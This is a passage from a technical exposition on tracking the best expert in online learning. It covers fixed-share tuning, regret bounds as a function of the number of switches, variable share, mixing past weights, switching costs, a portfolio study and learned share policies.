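[S · ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − S) · ln(1/(1 − α))] / η.

Its derivative is zero when S/α = (T − 1 − S)/(1 − α), which gives

α = S/(T − 1).

The optimal share rate is the fraction of the T − 1 opportunities to switch that the comparison sequence takes. Bousquet gives the same optimum for the original form of the update in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*. Converting from that form multiplies the rate by N/(N − 1), so in the running example the slightly sharper bound from the mixture over sequences has its minimum at 0.00011 instead of 0.0001. The difference has no practical importance, and the measured regret is also lowest at about 0.0001.

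Neither N nor η affects this choice of α. With more experts, each switch adds more to the regret bound, but the increase does not depend on α, and η divides both terms equally. The learner must, however, either know S and T in advance or learn the rate as it goes.

A user who cares about performance over short stretches may prefer a guarantee against the best single expert on any interval of up to τ rounds. Minimising the adaptive bound then gives α = 1/τ, which doesn't require an estimate of S. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that, with η tuned as well, the regret on every such interval is at most √((τ/2) · ln(eNτ)). With τ = 100, the share rate would be 0.01, which adds about 200 to the regret in the running example because the best expert changes only once.

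### The penalty for a wrong rate

Under log loss, with η = 1, the penalty has a simple form. Write α* for S/(T − 1). Choosing α instead of α* raises the bound by

(T − 1) · D(α*‖α), where D(α*‖α) = α* · ln(α*/α) + (1 − α*) · ln((1 − α*)/(1 − α)).

D is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability α* and one that lands heads with probability α. It is zero only when the two rates are equal.

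This formula compares two bounds, and the loss itself might behave differently. Monteleoni and Jaakkola prove a corresponding result for the loss in *Online Learning of Non-stationary Sequences*. If α* instead stands for the share rate that would have given the lowest loss on the actual data, the loss of fixed share with any other α is higher by at most (T − 1) · D(α*‖α). The number of experts does not appear in this limit. The two results can refer to different ideal rates because, as Koolen and de Rooij point out, the rate that minimises the bound need not be the one that suits the data best.

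For a fixed pair of rates, the penalty grows in proportion to T. Monteleoni and Jaakkola also derive a lower bound that matches the upper bound in a limiting case, so the loss from a wrong rate may actually grow this fast on some sequences.

When changes are rare, it matters a great deal whether the share rate is too high or too low. With T = 10,000 rounds and S = 1 change, the ideal rate is about 0.0001, and the penalties under log loss for missing it are as follows.

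| Chosen rate | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 times too large | 94.9 |
| 0.001 | 10 times too large | 6.7 |
| 0.00001 | 10 times too small | 1.4 |
| 0.000001 | 100 times too small | 3.6 |

For comparison, the whole bound at the ideal rate is about 14.8. If the chosen rate is c times too large but still small, the penalty is close to S · (c − 1 − ln c), which grows in proportion to c. If it is c times too small, the penalty is close to S · (ln c − 1 + 1/c), which grows only with the logarithm of c. A rate that is too large adds loss in every round. When the rate is too small, the extra loss comes only at a switch, where recovery takes a few more rounds.

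The same asymmetry appears in the running example, where the losses are not log losses. A share rate ten times too small raises the tracking regret from 26.0 to about 29, and a rate 100 times too small raises it to about 33. Rates too large by the same factors raise it to about 40 and 217. The asymmetry fades as switches become more frequent. If the comparison sequence switched in half of all rounds, rates of 0.25 and 0.75 would have equal penalties.

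The best share rate can be extremely low, as it was in Monteleoni and Jaakkola's experiment on wireless networks. A wireless device saves energy by sleeping, but data waits while it sleeps. Each expert was a fixed sleeping time, and the loss combined energy use with delay. On a four-hour trace of real network traffic, with about 26,000 learning steps, fixed share did worse than exponential weights at most share rates, but better when the rate α was below a very small value.

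On some data, the best share rate is zero because the same forecaster stays best throughout. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) tested fixed share with α = 0.02, along with several other methods, on four real data streams. Each stream had four segments, but one forecaster was best in all of them, and no method beat it. On such data, sharing adds loss in every round, and there is never a switch to recover from. The paper also used an artificial stream with four segments of 500 rounds and a different best forecaster in each. Even there, S/(T − 1) is only 0.0015, less than a tenth of the share rate tested.

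### How the learning rate changes recovery

The limit on recovery time is inversely proportional to the learning rate η, so doubling η halves it. With exponential weights, η had no effect on when B overtook A, because a higher η made B recover faster but also put it further behind before the change. With fixed share, the floor on B's weight limits how far behind it can fall.

In the running example, a higher η both shortens recovery and reduces the weight off the best expert. With α = 0.001 and η = 1, the recovery limit is 18.4 rounds, the same as with α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, but the weight off the best expert is only 0.23 per cent instead of 38 per cent. A higher η helps here because the best expert wins by the same margin in every round. Real losses fluctuate, and a learner with a high η can respond to a lucky streak as if the best expert had changed.

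A rival overtakes the leader if it beats it by ln(N/α)/η in total loss over some stretch of rounds, however long the leader has been ahead. For α = 0.001 and N = 10, this threshold is 18.4 at η = 0.5 but only 1.8 at η = 5. Suppose each round's loss is 0 or 1, and the best expert loses 1 with probability 0.25 and each rival with probability 0.75, all independently. The average gap is still 0.5. At η = 5, a rival takes the lead if it is right twice in a row while the best expert is wrong both times. With nine rivals, the probability that at least one does this in a given pair of rounds is about 1 in 36. At η = 0.5, a rival at the floor would need about 19 more rounds in which it is right and the best expert is wrong than rounds in which the reverse happens. This is extremely unlikely because the rival loses ground on average.

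Lowering α also raises the threshold, but only slowly. At η = 5, even α = 10^(−6) gives a threshold of just 3.2, so a very small share rate cannot make up for a learning rate that is far too high.

The term ηT/8 in the bound is a worst-case allowance for such fluctuations. For a given α, the bound is lowest at

η = √(8K/T), where K = ln N + S · ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − S) · ln(1/(1 − α)).

With α = 0.0001, the running example has K = 14.8 and η = 0.109. Lowering η from 0.5 to 0.109 reduces the bound from 655 to 272 but raises the recovery limit from 46 rounds to about 210. The smaller η is a poor choice for losses as steady as those in the example, but it protects the learner against the worst possible sequence.

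Log loss and other exp-concave losses do not need this allowance, so the bound is tightest at the largest permitted η, and only α is left to choose.

### No sharing and complete sharing

As α approaches zero, ln(N/α) grows without limit, and so does the formula's upper bound on the recovery time. The actual recovery time stays finite because the old expert's lead is finite. At α = 0, it equals the 5,000 rounds B needed under exponential weights. The extra loss from sharing in quiet periods also vanishes, and under log loss the learner becomes an ordinary Bayesian mixture, as Koolen and de Rooij note. But the relative entropy D(α*‖0) is infinite whenever S is at least one, so a rate that is too small is a mild error only if it is still above zero.

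At α = 1 the weights are always uniform, so the new best expert has no deficit to make up after a change, but it can never outweigh the old leader either. In the running example, 90 per cent of the weight is on experts that lose 0.5 more per round than the best one, so the excess loss is 0.45 per round, or 4,500 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,504 for a learner that never shares.

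## How the cost grows with the number of change points

Each extra switch in the comparison sequence raises the tracking bound, because the learner has to discover both when the switch happens and which expert the sequence switches to. We can measure this difficulty by the length of a message that describes the sequence.

### The description length of a sequence

Suppose someone who has seen all the losses wants to tell a colleague which sequence of experts was best. The message has to name S + 1 experts, one for each segment, and each name takes ln N nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It also has to mark which of the T − 1 gaps between rounds contain a switch. A code suited to a fraction S/(T − 1) of switches does this in (T − 1) · H(S/(T − 1)) nats. H is the binary entropy, which for a fraction x equals x · ln(1/x) + (1 − x) · ln(1/(1 − x)). The description length is therefore

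K = (S + 1) ln N + (T − 1) · H(S/(T − 1)).

This is the K from the formula for the best learning rate, with the optimal share rate α = S/(T − 1). Koolen and de Rooij show that the second term lies between S ln((T − 1)/S) and S ln((T − 1)/S) + S + 1. When switches are rare, their timing therefore adds about S ln(T/S) nats, plus roughly one nat per switch.

With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and 10 switches, it takes 25.3 nats to specify which experts are used and 79.1 to specify when the switches happen. Each further switch would add about 9.2 nats. At 1,000 switches, a further switch would add only 4.5 nats, because switches that come every ten rounds on average take fewer nats to locate. Specifying the experts also takes fewer nats if the same few keep returning and the code exploits that.

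### From description length to regret

For log loss, the tuned fixed-share bound is exactly K. For general losses between 0 and 1, the best learning rate, √(8K/T), gives

tracking regret ≤ √(TK/2).

This bound is the static bound with ln N replaced by K. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* states it in this form for the case without trading costs. A corollary by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is slightly looser, because the choice of the first expert counts as one more change. For 10 switches, the corollary gives a bound of 746 instead of 722.

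The table shows the bounds for N = 10 and T = 10,000.

| Switches S | Average segment | Best η | Bound for log loss (K) | Bound for losses in [0, 1] | The latter per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 rounds | 0.04 | 2.3 | 107 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.11 | 14.8 | 272 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 909 | 0.29 | 104 | 722 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.80 | 793 | 1,991 | 0.199 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.1 | 5,556 | 5,270 | 0.527 |

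The two bounds are on different scales because log loss is unbounded. Starting from 10 or more switches, a tenfold increase in their number multiplies the bound for log loss by between seven and eight, and the bound for losses in [0, 1] by about 2.7.

### Changes at a constant rate

If the best expert changes every m rounds on average, however long the data run, then K grows in proportion to T and so does the bound. The regret per round no longer shrinks towards zero. It settles at about

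√(ln(eNm) / (2m)),

which is 0.2 for ten experts and a change every 100 rounds. A longer horizon does not help, because the learner has to start searching again at every change. The average regret vanishes only if S grows more slowly than T.

At a constant rate of change, the bound is still informative unless the rate is too high. A learner that ignores the data and gives ten experts equal weight loses at most 0.9 more per round than the best expert. The tuned fixed-share bound passes 0.9 per round at about 4,100 switches in 10,000 rounds, so beyond that point it is weaker than the guarantee for equal weights.

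### When tracking pays

A sequence with more switches has a lower loss of its own, so a higher regret against it can still mean a lower total loss for the learner. Write g for the loss per round that switching saves, meaning the loss of the best single expert minus the loss of the best sequence, divided by T. Tracking has the better guarantee if

gT > √(TK/2) − √(T ln N / 2).

Suppose experts A and B from the running example take turns being best, so that switching between them lowers the loss by 0.25 per round, or about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. With one switch, the bound is 165 higher than the static bound, so tracking is clearly worthwhile. With 100 switches, it is 1,883 higher, which leaves a modest gain. With 1,000, it is 5,163 higher, about twice what switching saves.

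Over a long horizon the static term becomes negligible, and the condition turns into a minimum segment length:

m > ln(eNm) / (2g²).

For log loss the condition is m > ln(eNm)/g. With ten experts, the break-even lengths are as follows.

| Loss saved per round (g) | Losses in [0, 1] | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59 rounds | 26 rounds |
| 0.10 | 473 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 2,200 | 169 |
| 0.01 | about 72,500 | 1,023 |

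For losses in [0, 1], halving the saving makes the required segment more than four times as long. The worst-case guarantee alone therefore justifies tracking for a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy only if each segment lasts tens of thousands of rounds. Shorter segments are enough when the data are easier than the worst case.

A brief interruption has its own threshold. Suppose A leads throughout, except for a stretch in which B does better by Δ per round. A comparison sequence that follows B through this stretch needs two extra switches, there and back, and they add about 2 ln(N/α)/η to the bound. The detour is worth following only if it lasts longer than

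2 ln(N/α) / (ηΔ),

which is twice the limit on the recovery time. For α = 0.001 in the running example, this is 74 rounds. The actual threshold there is about 58, because B needs 29 rounds to overtake A, and after a detour of that length A needs about as long again to regain the lead.

Bousquet and Warmuth's simulations fit this account. In the simulation where fixed share did better than exponential weights, following the good expert saves about 60 in square loss compared with staying on expert 1, while the six switches add about 49 to the bound. In the simulation where fixed share did worse, the second expert's segments lasted 50 rounds, far short of the roughly 194 needed for switching to that expert and back to save as much loss as it adds to the bound.

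### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the cost

For log loss, a counting argument shows that almost none of the regret is avoidable in the worst case. Suppose there are N possible outcomes and expert i always gives probability 1 to outcome i. Each sequence of experts then has zero loss on exactly one sequence of outcomes. The learner's forecasts assign a probability to every sequence of outcomes, and these probabilities sum to one. If the comparison class contains M sequences of experts, the learner must therefore give probability 1/M or less to at least one of the M matching outcome sequences. On that sequence, its loss and regret are both at least ln M.

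*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2011) gives the exact value of M for at most S switches as the sum, over j from 0 to S, of the number of ways to choose j of the T − 1 gaps, times N(N − 1)^j. For 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and 10 switches, ln M is 101.3 and the fixed-share bound is 104.4. For 1,000 switches, ln M is 5,446 and the bound is 5,556. No algorithm can lower the worst-case bound by more than about 3 per cent in the first case or 2 per cent in the second. For exp-concave losses in general, the paper cites a lower bound of order (S + 1) ln T, which fixed share matches up to a constant factor when N and S are fixed.

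For general bounded losses, the following argument gives only a range for the best possible guarantee. Suppose every expert's loss in every round is an independent coin flip, 0 or 1. Over a block of 100 rounds, any learner loses 50 on average, while the best of ten experts loses only about 42.3, so the learner's expected regret is about 7.7 per block. A comparison sequence that picks the best expert in each of 100 blocks makes at most 99 switches, and the learner's expected regret against it is about 770. The tuned bound for 100 switches is 1,991, so the best possible guarantee lies between about 770 and 1,991.

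Cutting the horizon into blocks in this way gives a lower bound of order √(ST ln N), so regret has to grow with the square root of the number of switches. This bound leaves out the regret from not knowing when the switches occur. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* describes the full bound of order √(ST ln(NT/S)) as unimprovable in general. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) makes the weaker claim that its own, similar tracking bound is optimal up to a factor of log T. The coin-flip argument supports only the weaker claim.

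Any regret bound that holds on every interval must include a logarithm of T. Daniely and Mansour (2019) prove in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(length × ln(NT)) on some interval. Their proof divides the horizon into blocks of about log T rounds. If a learner keeps its regret very low in every block, an adversary can force a tiny extra loss in each one, and these losses add up to far more than √(T ln T) over the whole horizon. The result concerns only the worst interval, and a learner could have high regret there without having high tracking regret overall.

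### Smaller bounds for easy sequences

The factor T in √(TK/2) allows for losses that fluctuate as much as possible in every round. Several bounds replace it with a measure of how difficult the losses actually were:

- First-order bounds, such as one by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, use the total loss of the best sequence.
- Second-order bounds use the sum of its squared losses, which is never larger, because each loss is at most 1.
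- Path-length bounds use the movement of the losses. For each round, one takes the largest change in any expert's loss since the round before, squares it, and adds up the results.

*Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* gives a second-order algorithm and a path-length algorithm. Both use projection to keep every weight above a floor. The second-order algorithm multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η × loss instead of exp(−η × loss). The path-length algorithm sets its weights as if the next losses will equal the last ones, then corrects them once the true losses arrive.

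In the running example with one switch, T is 10,000, the best sequence's total loss is 2,500, and its squared losses sum to 625. The path length is only 0.81 because the losses rarely change. The paper's general bound is about 932, its second-order bound is 236, and its path-length bound is 10. With coin-flip losses, some expert's loss changes in nearly every round, so the path length is close to T and the path-length bound offers no improvement.

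If the best sequence has no loss, the second-order bound no longer contains √T. For 10 switches it is about 217, roughly twice the description length, compared with 722 for tuned fixed share. The learner still incurs extra loss while finding the experts and the switches, but little because of noise.

To tune these algorithms, the user must know T, S and the relevant measure of difficulty in advance. For the path-length version, the paper removes the need to know the path length by halving the learning rate whenever the path length observed so far becomes too large for the current rate. The same approach fails for the second-order version, because the sum of the best sequence's squared losses can fall when new data change which sequence is best. In 2019 this problem was open even for static regret.

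### When moving weight costs money

So far the learner could move its weight without penalty, but in practice changing experts may mean trading shares, restarting a machine or loading another model. Daniely and Mansour study a learner that picks one expert per round and incurs a switching cost D whenever it changes its pick. When the weights change between rounds, the learner can coordinate its random picks so that it switches with probability equal to the total weight moved. Its expected switching cost is therefore D times the weight moved.

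Their version of fixed share targets intervals of up to τ rounds. It adds 1/(Nτ) to every weight after the loss update, rescales the weights to sum to one, and sets η = √(ln(Nτ)/(Dτ)). The analysis has two parts. Without switching costs, the regret on such an interval is at most 2 ln(Nτ)/η + ητ. The weights also move by at most η per round, which adds at most Dητ. For D of at least 1, the total is at most

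4 · √(Dτ ln(Nτ)).

A switching cost of D therefore multiplies the regret by about √D. It also divides the learning rate by the same factor, so the learner recovers more slowly after a change, and the break-even segment length grows roughly in proportion to D. If the interval length τ is less than 16D ln(Nτ), the algorithm does not move its weights. With ten experts, this threshold is about 113 rounds when D = 1 and about 1,540 when D = 10. The best lower bound known to Daniely and Mansour does not rule out somewhat lower regret when D is large.

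If the learner only has to match a single expert, switching costs do not change how its regret grows with T. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) cites algorithms that keep the regret at order √(T ln N) by switching rarely. With bandit feedback, however, the rate is higher, of order (T/ln T)^(2/3) according to *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026). A tracking learner cannot always switch so rarely. In an example by Daniely and Mansour, two experts take turns being best and worst, swapping every T^(1/10) rounds. Any learner with low regret on every interval has to move most of its weight back and forth, making at least about T^(9/10)/2 switches, which for large T is far more than √(T ln T).

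*Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management*, from September 2026, applies fixed share to investment. Each expert uses a different number of past trading days to choose a portfolio, weighing expected return against risk and trading costs. Fixed share then averages the portfolios. Turnover arises both when the experts adjust their portfolios and when the learner moves weight between them. For example, if one expert always holds stock X and another always holds stock Y, neither trades, but a learner that moves all its weight from the first to the second has to sell all its X and buy Y.

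The study therefore adds to the regret bound the cost rate c times the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. In each round that sum is at most η times the spread of the experts' losses plus 2α(1 − 1/N). The second term comes from the share step, so the best share rate is now below S/(T − 1). This per-round limit is loose in quiet periods, when the loss update and the share step largely cancel and the weights hardly move. The benchmark is demanding, however, because the comparison sequence includes the cost of its experts' own trades but no cost for switching between experts.

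At the study's cost rate of 0.1 per cent, trading costs barely affect the regret bound. For losses between 0 and 1, ten experts, 10,000 rounds and 10 switches, they raise it from 722 to about 727. A rate of 10 per cent would raise it to about 1,120. The regret per round still tends to zero as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The study first tested the method on an artificial market of 32 stocks over 2,000 days. Average returns over the past 63 days drove the market for the first 1,000 days, and five-day averages did after that. Fixed share moved its weight to the five-day expert faster than exponential weights did. The study then used real prices and eight windows, from five to 126 days. The table compares cumulative returns after trading costs, including those of the universal portfolio, an older method that averages over all fixed allocations.

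| | Dow Jones stocks, March 2021 to February 2024 | S&P 500 stocks, January 2020 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 21.2% | 567% |
| Fixed share | 17.7% | 461% |
| Universal portfolio | 48.7% | 205% |
| Worst and best single window | 1.2% and 98.4% | 256% and 1,913% |

Fixed share earned less than exponential weights in both samples, and the best single window earned far more than either. The S&P 500 returns probably overstate how well every method would have done, because the study left out companies that joined or left the index during the period.

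These results are weak evidence about tracking because the weights stayed close to uniform throughout. The study had no estimate of how often the best window changed, so it set S with a formula that depends only on T. For the roughly 750 trading days in the Dow Jones sample, the formula allows up to about 60 switches, or one every 12 or 13 days. This implies a share rate of up to about 8 per cent, which is high enough to pull the weights back towards uniform whenever the windows' daily returns differ only slightly.

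## Choosing the share rate and where the shared weight goes

The best share rate, S/(T − 1), depends on how often the best expert will change, which the learner rarely knows in advance. Fixed share also divides the shared weight equally, even if a few experts are much more likely than the rest to be the best next.

### Running several share rates at once

A learner that does not know the best α can run several copies of fixed share, each with its own rate, and treat the copies as experts. An outer exponential-weights learner starts with equal weights on the copies and combines their predictions by taking a weighted average of the weights they give each original expert. After each round, it multiplies each copy's weight by that copy's Z(t), the normalising number from the loss update, and rescales the results to sum to one. Z(t) is larger for a copy that had more weight on experts with low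 loss in that round.

With G copies, this learner's regret is at most ln G / η above the bound for any one copy. The proof is the same as for the mixture over sequences, except that the total weight is also summed over the copies. If the outer learner scored the copies by their average losses instead, the proof would need Hoeffding's inequality twice, which would add a second term proportional to T to the bound.

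The rates can be far apart, because a slightly wrong rate does little harm. For T = 10,000, the 14 rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., 0.00006 cover nearly the whole useful range. Under log loss, searching among them adds ln 14, or about 2.6, to the regret. When switches are rare, using the nearest rate on the grid instead of the ideal one adds at most about 0.06 per switch.

Monteleoni and Jaakkola chose the grid for their Learn-α algorithm to keep this second penalty below a constant for every possible ideal rate. For small errors in the rate, the penalty grows with T times the square of the error, so the grid needs about √T rates. With T = 10,000, that means about 100 copies, and the search adds ln 100, or about 4.6.

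Koolen and de Rooij identify two weaknesses. The user must know T beforehand, and a numerical optimisation sets the number and positions of the rates, so the regret bound is known only up to a constant. They cite later work with an explicit grid, which the learner can also refine as it goes, though this raises the regret somewhat.

Monteleoni, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking climate models*, applied Learn-α to more than 100 years of temperature data, with 20 global climate models as the experts. According to the slides for *Tracking Climate Models*, no model predicts best all the time, and the best predictor known until then was the average of all the models. On past global temperatures, Learn-α had a lower mean loss than this average and came close to the best single model in hindsight. Exponential weights is also designed to match the best single model, so we can't tell from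 this comparison how much the switching contributed.

A grid of share rates is a less complete solution when losses are only bounded, because the best learning rate η also depends on S, and these copies all use the same η.

### Averaging over every share rate

Bousquet replaces the grid with a prior over all rates between 0 and 1. The prior probability of a sequence of experts is then its average probability over the possible rates. The prior is the Beta(½, ½) distribution, a standard choice for estimating the bias of a coin, and it leads to a simple rule. If a sequence has made k switches in its first t rounds, it switches again with probability

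(k + ½) / t.

A sequence with no switches in 5,000 rounds therefore switches next with probability 0.0001, and one with 50 switches does so with probability 0.0101.

Because this probability depends on k, the learner needs a separate weight for each combination of expert and number of switches. After the loss update, the weight for expert i and k switches keeps a fraction (t − k − ½)/t of its value and gains part of the other experts' weights for k − 1 switches.

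Under log loss, the regret is at most ln 2 + ½ ln(T − 1) above the bound for the best rate, however many switches there are. This is 5.3 for T = 10,000, and it equals the extra loss from having to learn a coin's bias from T − 1 tosses. The disadvantage is that the learner stores N·t weights in round t, or 100,000 for 10 experts by round 10,000, and its total running time grows with T². Volf and Willems had earlier described an equivalent method for combining two data compressors.

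### Share rates that fall over time

The learner can avoid the grid and the extra weights by using a share rate of about 1/t after round t. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this update decreasing share. The update stores N weights, as fixed share does, and doesn't require the learner to know S or T.

Koolen and de Rooij analyse the rate 1 − e^(−c/t), which is close to c/t. With c = 1 and log loss, they obtain

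tracking regret ≤ (S + 1) ln N + (S + 1) ln(T − 1) + 1.

The timing of each switch adds about ln(T/S) + 1 to the bound for tuned fixed share and up to ln T to the bound for this learner. The difference grows with the number of switches. The table shows how far each method's bound exceeds that of fixed share with the ideal rate, for N = 10, T = 10,000 and log loss.

| Switches S | 14 rates on a grid | Prior over all rates | Rate of about 1/t |
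|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 23 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 371 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 5.3 | 5,969 |
| Weights stored at the end | 140 | 100,000 | 10 |

The last column assumes that every switch comes as late as possible. If the switches were evenly spread, its values would be lower by about one per switch, but a falling rate would still suit only data that change rarely. For up to 100 switches, the small grid does nearly as well as the full prior, and it needs far less memory.

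Recovery slows only a little as the share rate falls. In the running example, the recovery limit is about 43 rounds for a change at round 5,000 and about 71 rounds for a change at round 5,000,000.

With a share rate of 1/t, the regret grows with ln T even when there are no switches. Koolen and de Rooij therefore also consider rates that fall slightly faster, roughly as 1/(t ln² t), so that the sum of all future rates is finite. The regret then depends on the time of the last switch instead of T. With no switch, it is at most ln N + 1 for any horizon. With one switch at round 5,000, the bound is 3.6 above that of tuned fixed share, compared with 8.5 for the 1/t rate. But each late switch adds about 4.4 more to the bound than it does with the 1/t rate.

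The intended problems include model selection, where a simple model predicts best on little data and a complex one eventually overtakes it permanently.

*Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) obtains a falling rate differently, by using specialists, which are experts that predict in some rounds and sleep in the others. For tracking, it creates one specialist for every expert and every interval of rounds. The specialist copies the expert during its interval and sleeps outside it, so a sequence with S switches corresponds to S + 1 specialists taking turns. There are infinitely many specialists, but the learner only needs the total weight of the awake specialists for each of the N experts. Each total takes constant time to update.

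The specialists that wake after round t hold exactly 1/(t + 1) of the awake weight, divided equally among the experts, so the algorithm is fixed share with a rate of 1/(t + 1). Freund and colleagues prove a bound of about 2 ln T per segment, because their bound has separate terms for the start and the end of each interval. The analysis of falling rates gives only about ln T per segment.

All these methods treat switches as independent, so they cannot exploit switches that come in clusters. Koolen and de Rooij describe a model that assigns probabilities to the lengths of the segments instead. In general its running time also grows with T². Dropping some of the possible segment starts reduces the work in round t to about N ln t but increases regret.

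### Sharing in proportion to loss

In variable share, Herbster and Warmuth's other algorithm, an expert gives up weight only when it makes losses. After the loss update, expert i keeps a fraction (1 − α)^ℓ(t, i) of its weight. The rest goes into a pool, which the learner divides among the experts. With equal division among all N, the new weights are

w(t+1, i) = (1 − α)^ℓ(t, i) · v(t, i) + P(t)/N,

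where P(t) is the total weight in the pool. When α is small, an expert contributes a fraction of about α times its loss. If every expert loses 1, the update is identical to fixed share. If every expert loses 0, no weight moves.

In the round worked by hand earlier, with losses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 and α = 0.03, the pool contains 1.7 per cent of the weight instead of 3 per cent. The weights after sharing are 0.869, 0.112 and 0.019, compared with 0.863, 0.114 and 0.023 under fixed share.

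The difference is greater when the leader has no loss. Suppose the best expert in the running example lost 0 per round and the others lost 0.5. Once A had taken over, variable share would move no weight away from it, so there would be no excess loss in quiet rounds. After the change, A would lose 0.5 per round and start sharing its weight. With α = 0.001, B would overtake A after about 35 rounds, compared with 29 under fixed share.

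In the telescoping proof, a round without a switch now adds at most ℓ · ln(1/(1 − α)), where ℓ is the comparison expert's loss in that round. Together, these rounds add at most L · ln(1/(1 − α)), where L is the total loss of the comparison sequence, so T no longer appears. But the weights have no lower bound, so the new expert may have almost no weight at a switch. It is only sure to have enough for the proof once the old expert has lost about 1 in total and passed on a fraction of about α of its weight. This delay adds only a constant per switch.

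The extra loss is then of order

S ln N + S ln(L/S)

instead of S ln N + S ln(T/S). With 10 switches in 10,000 rounds, ln(T/S) is 6.9. If the best sequence loses 2,500 in total, as in the running example, ln(L/S) is 5.5, which is a small improvement. If it loses 50, ln(L/S) is only 1.6.

This result has several conditions:

- Each loss must lie between 0 and 1, so variable share does not apply to log loss.
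- The loss must allow a bound without the term ηT/8, as squared error does. Otherwise T comes back through Hoeffding's inequality.
- The user needs estimates of S and L to set the share rate.

*Anomaly detection with superexperts under delayed feedback* (2020) points out that for a fixed α the bound multiplies the comparison sequence's loss by a factor above one, so the regret could still grow in proportion to L. The paper therefore sets α = S/(2S + L), which keeps the term L · ln(1/(1 − α)) to at most S, again a constant per switch.

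Bousquet and Warmuth found that variable share did better in their simulations than sharing at a constant rate. They also proposed a simpler version that adds up the learner's own loss, performs a share step only when the sum reaches 1, and then resets the sum to zero.

### Experts that return

When the best sequence keeps returning to the same few experts, dividing the shared weight equally gives most of it to experts the sequence never uses. Yoav Freund posed this case as an open problem. The best sequence makes S switches but uses only m of the N experts, with m much smaller than both N and S. One could describe such a sequence by naming the m experts once and then choosing among them for each segment.

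One could run fixed share on every set of m experts and combine the results. With 20,000 experts and m = 3, this would require about 4 × 10¹² weights.

Bousquet and Warmuth's solution is to share weight with the learner's own past. Let v(q) be the whole set of weights after the loss update in round q, and let v(0) be the uniform weights. The next weights are

w(t+1) = (1 − α) · v(t) + α · [a weighted average of v(0), v(1), …, v(t−1)].

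In fixed share, the average puts everything on v(0). The uniform-past scheme gives all the past weights equal coefficients, and the decaying-past scheme makes the coefficient of v(q) proportional to 1/(t − q), so recent weights count for more.

Under the uniform-past scheme, an expert that led before receives a large part of the shared weight because it had a large weight in those earlier rounds. In the simulation with 20,000 experts and segments of 200 rounds, expert 1 returns at round 401 after leading for about half the time. It then receives roughly α/2 per round instead of α/20,000, which reduces the limit given by the recovery-time formula from about 101 rounds to about 41.

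For log loss and S/(T − 1) as the share rate, fixed share and the decaying-past scheme pay the same amount for rounds without a switch and for the factor α at each switch. They differ in what they pay to identify the experts:

- Fixed share pays (S + 1) ln N.
- The decaying-past scheme pays m ln N + S ln((T − 1)(m − 1)/S) + S ln(1 + ln T).

The regret bound for the decaying-past scheme thus includes ln N once for each of the m experts instead of once per segment. Each switch adds a term for locating an earlier round in which the right expert had a high weight. The table gives these terms for T = 10,000, S = 100 and m = 5, along with the length of the direct description.

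| Number of experts N | Fixed share | Decaying past | Direct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 233 | 843 | 146 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 881 | 185 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,395 | 901 | 205 |

The timing of the switches adds a further 560 to both bounds, so with a million experts the full bounds are about 1,955 and 1,461. With these values of T, S and m, the guarantee improves on fixed share only above roughly 6,000 experts, and it is much worse with ten. Apart from the small ln(1 + ln T) term, Bousquet and Warmuth's bound is at most about twice the length of the full description, because it effectively counts the positions of the switches twice.

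In their simulations, mixing helped even where the bounds do not predict it. Ten good experts out of 20,000 took turns of 200 rounds each, and the cycle ran three times. Fixed share had a slightly lower loss in the first cycle, because every leader was new. Mixing had a clearly lower loss in the later cycles, although each expert's turns came 2,000 rounds apart.

Mixing also worked on the alternating segments of 200 and 50 rounds, which were too short for fixed share. The second expert's weight rose a little higher with each appearance, and after five short segments it could become the largest within that expert's 50 rounds. With only one switch, no earlier expert becomes best again, and the two methods performed identically.

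The decaying-past scheme stores the weights from every round, which comes to 28 million numbers for N = 20,000 experts and t = 1,400 rounds. An approximation needs only about N ln t. The uniform-past scheme stores just the current weights and the average of the past ones, or 2N = 40,000 numbers. Its bound is weaker, but Bousquet and Warmuth found that it performed essentially as well, so it is the more practical scheme.

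Finding the best sequence in hindsight is also harder when the sequence is limited to m experts. Bousquet and Warmuth prove that this problem is NP-complete. Without the limit, dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to T·N·S.

Sometimes the user knows in advance which switches are likely. Koolen and de Rooij observe that if each expert fits a polynomial of a different degree, a switch from degree 10 to degree 11 is more plausible than one to degree 1,000. The learner can then send the shared weight mainly to an expert's neighbours. If each neighbour receives a quarter of it, identifying the next expert adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the bound when the switch is to a neighbour, compared with 6.9 when the weight is shared equally among 1,000 experts.

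### Learning when to share and with whom

Policy-Controlled Generalized Share, which Hu introduced in March 2026, learns both the share rate and the destination of the weight from data. After each round, a controller chooses a share rate α(t) and a probability distribution q(t) over the experts. The learner then sets

w(t+1, i) = (1 − α(t)) · v(t, i) + α(t) · q(t, i).

The controller can also set the learning rate. It chooses after seeing the losses of round t, as the protocol allows.

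For a constant η, the mixture proof still works. A switch to expert j after round t adds

[ln(1/α(t)) + ln(1/q(t, j))] / η

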